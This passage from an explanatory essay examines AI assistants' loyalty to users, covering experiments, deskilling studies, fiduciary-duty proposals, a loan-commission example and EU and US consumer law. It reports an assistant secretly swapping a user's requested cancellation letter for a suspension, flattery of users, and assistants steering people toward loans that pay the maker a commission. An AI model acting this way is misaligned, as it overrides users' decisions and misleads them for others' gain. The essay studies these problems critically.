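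Yang then tested how people respond, using 360 participants and an assistant with scripted replies. Participants backed a start-up, wrote a letter in its favour with the assistant, and later decided to withdraw their money and asked for a cancellation letter. When the assistant wrote the cancellation letter, 88% sent it. When it instead wrote a letter suspending the investment, 87% sent a letter, but 75% sent the suspension and only 12% sent a cancellation. These participants were no more likely than the first group to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision.

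Some of the 45 people who sent the suspension may have preferred it once they read it. Afterwards, 34 of them said they wanted to suspend and 11 said they still wanted to cancel. Yang gives weight to those 11, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because people changed their minds in every group. Among the 60 people whose assistant obeyed, 26 said afterwards that they would rather suspend. Only seven of the 60 had sent nothing, so at least 19 had sent a cancellation they no longer favoured. Still, the assistant that made the substitution clearly replaced people's decision with a different one without telling them.

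When the assistant openly questioned the decision, or asked permission to give its view first, every letter sent was the one the user had asked for, but only 47% to 61% of users sent one. An assistant that checks before acting therefore protects the user's decision but also stalls it. The delay may be worthwhile for a $10,000 investment but certainly isn't for a dinner reservation.

The scenarios were artificial, and the participants could not edit the letter themselves. Each history lasted only one conversation, so the results may not carry over to an agent with months of stored memory. The executive also gave no reason for his reversal, while a real executive might have. Newer models may behave differently. Still, the models could give an opinion without acting on it. When the executive asked for their view, the models, including GPT-5.5, which had written every letter, gave one based on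 the earlier conversation in 268 of 270 cases.

People sometimes want to be held to an earlier decision. Yang also collected public reports from users, including one from a programmer who had told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because he wanted to learn. When he later asked for a complete piece of code anyway, the assistant refused, and he was delighted. He had made the rule himself, whereas the executive had never asked to be held to his first opinion.

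### How an assistant could slow a change of mind

Users can at least notice outright resistance. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a more gradual effect, in which an assistant's picture of its user pulls the user back towards their old values. All three researchers work at Google DeepMind, part of the company that makes Gemini.

Write V for the user's values, M for the assistant's model of them, and E for the values that would suit the user's present circumstances. Leaving out the influence of friends and random experiment, the equations for each period are

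M(next) = M + λ(V − M)

V(next) = V + w(E − V) + α(M − V).

Here λ is how fast the assistant updates its model, w is how fast the user learns from experience, and α is how strongly the assistant influences the user. Now suppose circumstances drift steadily by v each period. Eventually M and V drift at the same speed, each some distance behind. The first equation then gives V − M = v/λ, and putting that into the second gives

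E − V = (v/w)(1 + α/λ).

Without an assistant, α is 0 and the user lags behind their circumstances by v/w. If α and λ are both 0.1, the lag doubles. If α stays at 0.1 but the assistant updates faster, with λ at 0.5, the lag is 20% longer than it would be without an assistant. An assistant that updated instantly would add little to the lag, but it would abandon the programmer's rule as soon as he asked.

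Tomašev and colleagues also describe a "trust trap" in their model. They assume that people use an assistant more when its picture of them matches their values, whether or not those values still suit their lives. The picture and the values can therefore match closely when both are out of date, and the company would still see a loyal customer.

These are assumptions, and nobody knows the true size of α. Whether old values deserve any weight is also a philosophical question. Tomašev and colleagues draw on L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences change what a person cares about, which would be a reason not to anchor anyone to their present values. They also cite Richard Pettigrew, who thinks rational choice should take account of a person's past, present and expected future values. On Pettigrew's view, an assistant's memory of what someone wanted last year is relevant, provided the assistant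 doesn't treat those wishes as final.

### Whether people lose skills they hand over

The best evidence on how AI affects skill comes from school, programming and medicine. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Turkey. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than pupils without one, but 17% worse on an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers improved practice scores even more and largely avoided the harm.

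In research for Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026). Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations tended to score higher than those who had it write the code. But they chose how to use it, so those who scored higher may have learned more because they were more curious.

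Both trials measured whether people learned something new. There is less evidence that people lose skills they already have. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI. The study was not a randomised trial, and the patients or the workload may also have changed.

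None of this concerns household administration, where much of the skill is not worth keeping. Someone who forgets how to find a cheap flight loses little as long as the agent finds one. The loss matters more when doing the task also taught them to judge the result. Someone who hasn't compared prices for three years has a poorer idea of what a kettle should cost, and they need that idea to judge a purchase on Wallet's approval screen.

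One possible remedy is to change the assistant's design without removing its help, as the hint-giving tutor did for pupils. A purchasing agent could show the two best alternatives beside its choice, with prices and one line of reasons. This could keep the user in practice at comparing options and would take only a few seconds. It would also make the user better at noticing when a rival had become the better buy, so the company has less reason to build it.

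## A proposal to make assistant companies owe users loyalty

The makers of purchasing agents have little commercial reason to help users spot a better rival. Two papers from 2026 argue that a company's obligations to its users should not depend on what is profitable. They propose that companies offering assistants owe their users a fiduciary duty, like the duties of care and loyalty that doctors, lawyers and some financial advisers already have.

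*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) proposes the duty of loyalty as a standard for both law and design. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) focuses on how companies should organise themselves and treats fiduciary duties as mainly moral. Neither paper claims that courts already hold chatbot companies to these duties.

### Trust in a fake friend

People question a friend's motives less often than a salesperson's. *The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) describes what can go wrong when people trust an AI agent that appears supportive while pursuing goals that differ from theirs. It lists four kinds of harm: covert advertising, political propaganda, nudges that change people's behaviour, and surveillance. Surveillance can harm people even if every answer they get is sound, because a company can use what they confide to sell to them elsewhere.

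Users could protect themselves by trusting the assistant less, but checking its answers would take up the time it was supposed to save.

Some designs make this kind of trust more likely. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of AI companions, uses the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for interfaces that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that they act in the product's interest rather than their own. The companion apps that made people feel guilty about saying goodbye fit this description well. A budgeting assistant fits less well, but people can still come to trust it as they would a friend if it is patient, remembers details and never seems to want anything.

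### Where the duty would come from

Lange starts from three features of the relationship between company and user. The company has discretion, because it chooses the assistant's training, personality and memory and can change them at any time. Users are vulnerable to those choices, which affect their time, mental health and decisions, and they can't inspect how the company chooses. They also come to rely on the assistant as they tell it more and fit their routines around it.

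Letting users read an assistant's reasoning might do little to protect them. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants who could see an AI's reasoning could not tell whether it served their interests or a hidden objective. But the AI had no hidden objective, so the study doesn't show that they would have missed a real one.

For Lange, a fiduciary duty requires an undertaking as well as discretion. One party must take on the job of serving the other, explicitly or implicitly, and the other must have good reason to rely on this. Discretion alone is not enough, since employers have a great deal of power over their staff without owing them a fiduciary's loyalty. Lange argues that a company can give an undertaking through design. When it builds an assistant for advice or support, it presents the assistant as attentive to users and invites them to depend on it. Fiduciary law can hold a party to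 such an undertaking even when the contract denies it. This matters for OpenAI, which tells users of ChatGPT's finance feature that it is not a fiduciary.

A British case suggests that courts may be harder to convince. In *Hopcraft v Close Brothers* (2025), the UK Supreme Court held that car dealers who arranged loans for their customers and took commission from the lenders owed those customers no fiduciary duty. The court reasoned that the dealers were selling cars for their own profit and had never undertaken to put that interest aside. One borrower still won under a separate law on unfair credit agreements, partly because the commission made up 55% of the total cost of his credit.

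Car buyers know that the dealer wants to sell them a car. Someone who has told an assistant about their debts for six months, and has seen nothing for sale, has more reason to think it is on their side. This difference weakens the argument an AI company could make that it, too, is simply selling a product.

Erickson bases the duty on humanlike design. If a company builds an agent that behaves like a personal adviser, it takes on an adviser's responsibilities. This answers the objection that a chatbot is a tool and tools owe nobody loyalty, since ordinary tools don't act as advisers and the duty would fall on the company anyway. But it may also let companies avoid the duty by changing the design. A company could make its assistant sound impersonal and still take commission on the loans it recommends, which would cost borrowers just as much.

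Lange's test is harder to avoid because it depends on what the company built the assistant for, how much personal information the assistant invites users to share, and how long the company expects people to use it. He thinks a general-purpose assistant meets the test once someone has used it for months and given it custom instructions and personal details. A tool meant for a single session probably does not.

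### When measuring engagement becomes a conflict of interest

Almost every adviser benefits when clients return, and nobody considers it a betrayal that a dentist earns more from patients who come back. Lange separates three kinds of measurement to explain why an AI company's interest in return visits is different.

Designing an assistant around measures of whether users benefited creates no conflict of interest. Training it to give correct answers about tax, for example, is what loyalty requires. Satisfaction ratings measure benefit imperfectly, so relying on them is at first a matter of competence rather than loyalty. The company becomes disloyal if it learns that the ratings are misleading and doesn't fix the problem because that would reduce engagement. Measures of engagement tied to retention or revenue create a conflict from the start if they influence how the company designs the assistant.

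By this standard, OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings in an April 2025 update looks like incompetence, and the company reversed the update within days. Its use of return visits to choose between versions of ChatGPT is closer to a conflict of interest. A dentist may hope that patients return, but she doesn't test many ways of talking to them and keep the one that brings the most back.

Lange also holds that a company can breach the duty without harming anyone. A trustee who puts the trust's money into a business she partly owns has done wrong even if the investment succeeds, because nobody can rely on a judgement made under that conflict. This standard is demanding for the industry, since nearly every company in it tracks retention. But users would not have to prove that a particular answer would have been better without the conflict.

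Erickson goes too far in saying that current assistants are designed to maximise engagement, since OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent and some companies earn nothing from an extra conversation. But his conclusion doesn't depend on that claim. He would let companies pursue engagement as long as it came second to the user's interests.

### What a loyal company would have to change

According to Lange, fiduciaries deal with a conflict of interest in three stages. They must eliminate it if they can. If they can't, they must neutralise it so that it does not affect their judgement. If that is impossible too, they must stop the activity that causes it.

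Most of his practical proposals are meant to neutralise a conflict of interest. Companies would separate the teams responsible for engagement from those that decide how the assistant behaves. For example, the OpenAI staff who had to meet the October 2025 target for daily users could not also choose the next model. A company that chose a version favouring engagement over some benefit to users would have to record why. Independent reviewers would examine the assistant's training and testing, and named managers would be responsible for the decisions.

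Finance offers a precedent for separating teams. In 2003, ten Wall Street firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges that their share analysts had slanted research to help win business for their investment bankers. The firms also had to stop the bankers from influencing analysts' pay. Separation may be harder in an AI company. A bank can forbid bankers from calling analysts, but if an AI company uses return visits to help decide which model to release, the commercial aim has already shaped the product. Lange accepts that current methods struggle to separate the two. If they can't, his third stage requires the company to stop using measures such as return visits to shape the assistant.

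Loyalty is one of four duties in his account. The duty of care would require companies to look for harm that builds up too slowly for users to notice. A company that could detect such harm but chose not to look would breach the duty even if nothing had gone wrong. The drawback is that companies would have to observe users more closely to find the harm.

The duty of candour would require companies to tell users before making important changes. OpenAI's sudden removal of GPT-4o in August 2025 would have breached this duty. Lange also cites research by De Freitas and colleagues on the companion app Replika. After an undisclosed update changed how the companions behaved, the share of posts about mental health in a user community rose about fivefold. The fourth duty, good faith, would limit the reasons for which a company may change an assistant that people already use.

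### Which loan to take

Suppose someone asks an assistant where to borrow $10,000 for three years. They qualify for loans from lenders A and B that differ only in interest rate, and lender B pays the assistant's maker a commission.

| | Interest rate | Monthly payment | Total interest | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A | 9% | $318 | $1,448 | None |
| Lender B | 12% | $332 | $1,957 | $300 |

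If the assistant recommends lender B, the company gains $300 and the borrower pays $509 more. The monthly payments differ by only $14, so the borrower may never suspect anything.

Erickson considers a similar case, in which someone asks about small-business loans and the company behind the assistant has taken money from payday lenders. He says the company must disclose the conflict, eliminate it or decline to give the advice. After disclosure, the borrower would know that lender B pays a $300 commission but might take the loan anyway, since disclosing a bank's interest made no detectable difference in the fund experiment. Refusing to advise would prevent steering but leave the borrower without help. Eliminating the commission is best for the borrower, provided the company can fund the service in some other way.

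The company might try to remove the conflict by charging both lenders the same $300. It would then have no reason to prefer lender B, but would still earn nothing if the borrower used savings or waited a year. The comparison might also leave out lenders that refused to pay. Hiding the commission from the model would not be enough either if the company chose between versions of the assistant by how much revenue they brought in.

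A loyal assistant would recommend lender A, say which lenders it had compared, and mention any cheaper way to get the money. It could still recommend lender B for a good reason, such as no fee for early repayment. US mortgage rules already work roughly like this, forbidding the people who arrange mortgages from steering a borrower to a loan because it pays them more, unless that loan is in the borrower's interest. Those rules cover loans secured on a home, so they would not apply to this loan.

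### Objections and replies

A company that has to act in users' interests might start deciding what those interests are. Erickson discusses someone who asks for the best vape. He thinks a loyal assistant could explain the risks and still answer, refusing only requests that are illegal or seriously unethical.

Lange goes further and treats some paternalism as a breach of good faith. He imagines a company that decides its users would be better off with an assistant that resists them more often. It announces the change, explains its reasons and expects to lose engagement. The company is overriding an arrangement that users chose, and sometimes their own written instructions, even though it isn't acting in its own interest. Lange would require a stronger justification for such a change and, where possible, a setting that lets users choose.

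This reply is less convincing when people want something that may be bad for them. Lange treats flattery as a breach of candour, so a loyal company would have to reduce it. But some subscribers who demanded GPT-4o's return liked how it treated them. Lange admits that someone has to judge whether a user has an unusual preference or cannot see the harm. He suggests that independent reviewers check the company's judgement, which would help, but the reviewers could be paternalistic too.

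Lina Khan and David Pozen made the best-known objection about shareholders in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), a response to an earlier proposal covering online platforms in general. They argued that directors already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, and can't also put users first when the two groups' interests conflict. But directors must pursue profit within the law, so a legal duty to users would limit what they could do for shareholders. Charles Schwab has shareholders, and its advisory subsidiaries still owe their clients loyalty. That duty did not stop the company from misleading clients for more than three years, however, which supports the sceptics.

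OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This gives directors more freedom to favour users but doesn't oblige them to put users first. Only shareholders with a large enough stake, not users, can sue to enforce the balance.

A more practical difficulty is that assistants have no fixed scope. A client hires a tax lawyer for tax advice, whereas people ask ChatGPT about tax, rashes and divorce. Lange replies that each duty's requirements can vary with the kind of assistant and how people use it. That seems workable for loyalty, since a company can refuse to sell its recommendations whatever the subject. The right standard of care is much less clear for an assistant that answers questions across many professions. A law could start with loyalty and leave professional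 competence to the rules for each field.

Critics can also fairly say that a breach would be hard to prove. ChatGPT often names different products when someone repeats a question, so a single recommendation of lender B doesn't prove a breach. Prohibiting the conflict of interest itself would make a breach easier to prove, because a regulator could look for the commission agreement and the company's records of how it chose the model. Courts can also make a fiduciary hand over an improper profit even if the client lost nothing. Deterrence would require penalties as well, because a company that expected to be caught one time in ten, and only had to hand over its profit when caught, would still keep an average of $270 from each $300 commission.

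Compliance costs could favour large companies. If independent reviews and record-keeping cost $2 million a year, a company with 100 million users would pay two cents per user, while one with 50,000 users would pay $40. Erickson replies that the industry has plenty of money, which is true of OpenAI and Google but not of a five-person start-up. A better reply is that a small company could avoid much of the work by taking no commissions and not using engagement to train or select its models, because it would then have far fewer conflicts to neutralise.

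### What the law already forbids

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if this leads people to a choice they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The Act also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

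These conditions are hard to meet. An assistant that calmly recommended lender B would cost the borrower $509, which a court might not consider significant harm. An assistant that pressed payday loans on someone in serious financial trouble would be a much stronger case.

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would go further. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The proposal would prohibit any business from running an online interface likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cases, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the law entered into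 force.

Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that the proposal defines continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. This matters particularly for assistants, because a companion app that manipulated someone into staying for ten more minutes might break the rules even if that person bought nothing.

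The proposal is gentler on designs that encourage compulsive use, including some AI interactions. Companies would mostly have to let users turn these features off. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the Commission considered having them off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Her objection is strong because most people leave defaults alone, as the pension study by Madrian and Shea showed.

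Companies can also design controls badly. According to 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots*, researchers criticized ChatGPT's break reminder, which let people choose only "keep chatting" or "this was helpful".

The proposal also contains the first EU rules for software that makes contracts on a consumer's behalf. Dolejš explains in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that users would have to choose at the start whether to confirm every contract, only certain kinds, or none. The rules would apply even if the user approved each purchase, so they would probably cover ChatGPT Wallet. Christoph Busch, a law professor, says a duty to inform users is meant to stop these assistants from becoming "double agents". The Commission generally relies on giving people information and settings, whereas a fiduciary duty would require the company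 to act in the user's interest even if the user never opened the settings.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet people's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but not bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must by default remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. Legislators removed an earlier provision against unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage excessive use. The law does not stop an assistant from recommending a sponsor's loan.

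The Federal Trade Commission can act against a statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. A company that called its loan advice impartial and hid lender B's commission would probably break this rule, but one that clearly disclosed the commission might not. Individuals can't sue under this federal law, but they can under many state laws.

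The law firm Hogan Lovells concludes that no existing set of EU rules fully covers the competition and consumer problems that AI agents raise. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* points out that existing rules also give little guidance on whether the consumer, the agent's provider or the seller should bear the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing.

### How the remedies compare

The loan example shows how differently the main remedies would work.

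| Remedy | Effect on lender B's commission | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Competition and reputation | The company may lose users who find out | Few borrowers find out |
| Disclosure | The borrower learns about the $300 | They may follow the advice anyway |
| Outside audits | Auditors test whether the commission changes the advice | They need access to the company's systems |
| Rules against manipulation | The company can't use deceptive or manipulative tactics to sell the loan | It can still recommend the loan politely |
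| Duty of loyalty | The company must stop the commission from affecting the advice | Courts have not settled whether it applies to chatbots |

Competition works best for things that users can judge. If an assistant keeps double-booking meetings, people will stop using it even if no regulator acts. Competition can also produce voluntary promises, such as Anthropic's pledge to keep ads out of Claude.

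Rules against manipulation have the advantage of being specific. A company can read a list of banned designs and remove them, while people could argue for years about what "act in the user's interest" requires. But specific rules don't cover new tactics, and a model that learns to keep people talking may find some.

DSA Observatory's *Policy Brief DFA* (2026) suggests a position between these two. EU law already requires businesses to show professional diligence, and the brief proposes stating explicitly that exploiting consumers' vulnerability, or a digital advantage over them, breaches that standard. The rule would apply to every business that deals with consumers online, so nobody would have to prove that an assistant came with a promise of loyalty. It would demand less than a fiduciary duty, because a business could still put its own interests first as long as it didn't exploit its customers.

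Audits are more useful when combined with a duty of loyalty. If an auditor found that commission raised lender B's share of recommendations from 20% to 25%, the company might have broken no existing law, but it would have breached a duty of loyalty. Without audits, enforcing that duty would depend largely on whistleblowers and chance discoveries.

Legislators could introduce the duty in stages, starting with a ban on commissions for recommending loans, insurance and investments, where mistakes are expensive and users struggle to notice them. A company could also accept the duty voluntarily by promising in its contract to act as a fiduciary and accepting that users could sue if it did not. This promise would be harder for a dishonest rival to copy than a friendly tone, because it would expose the rival to lawsuits.
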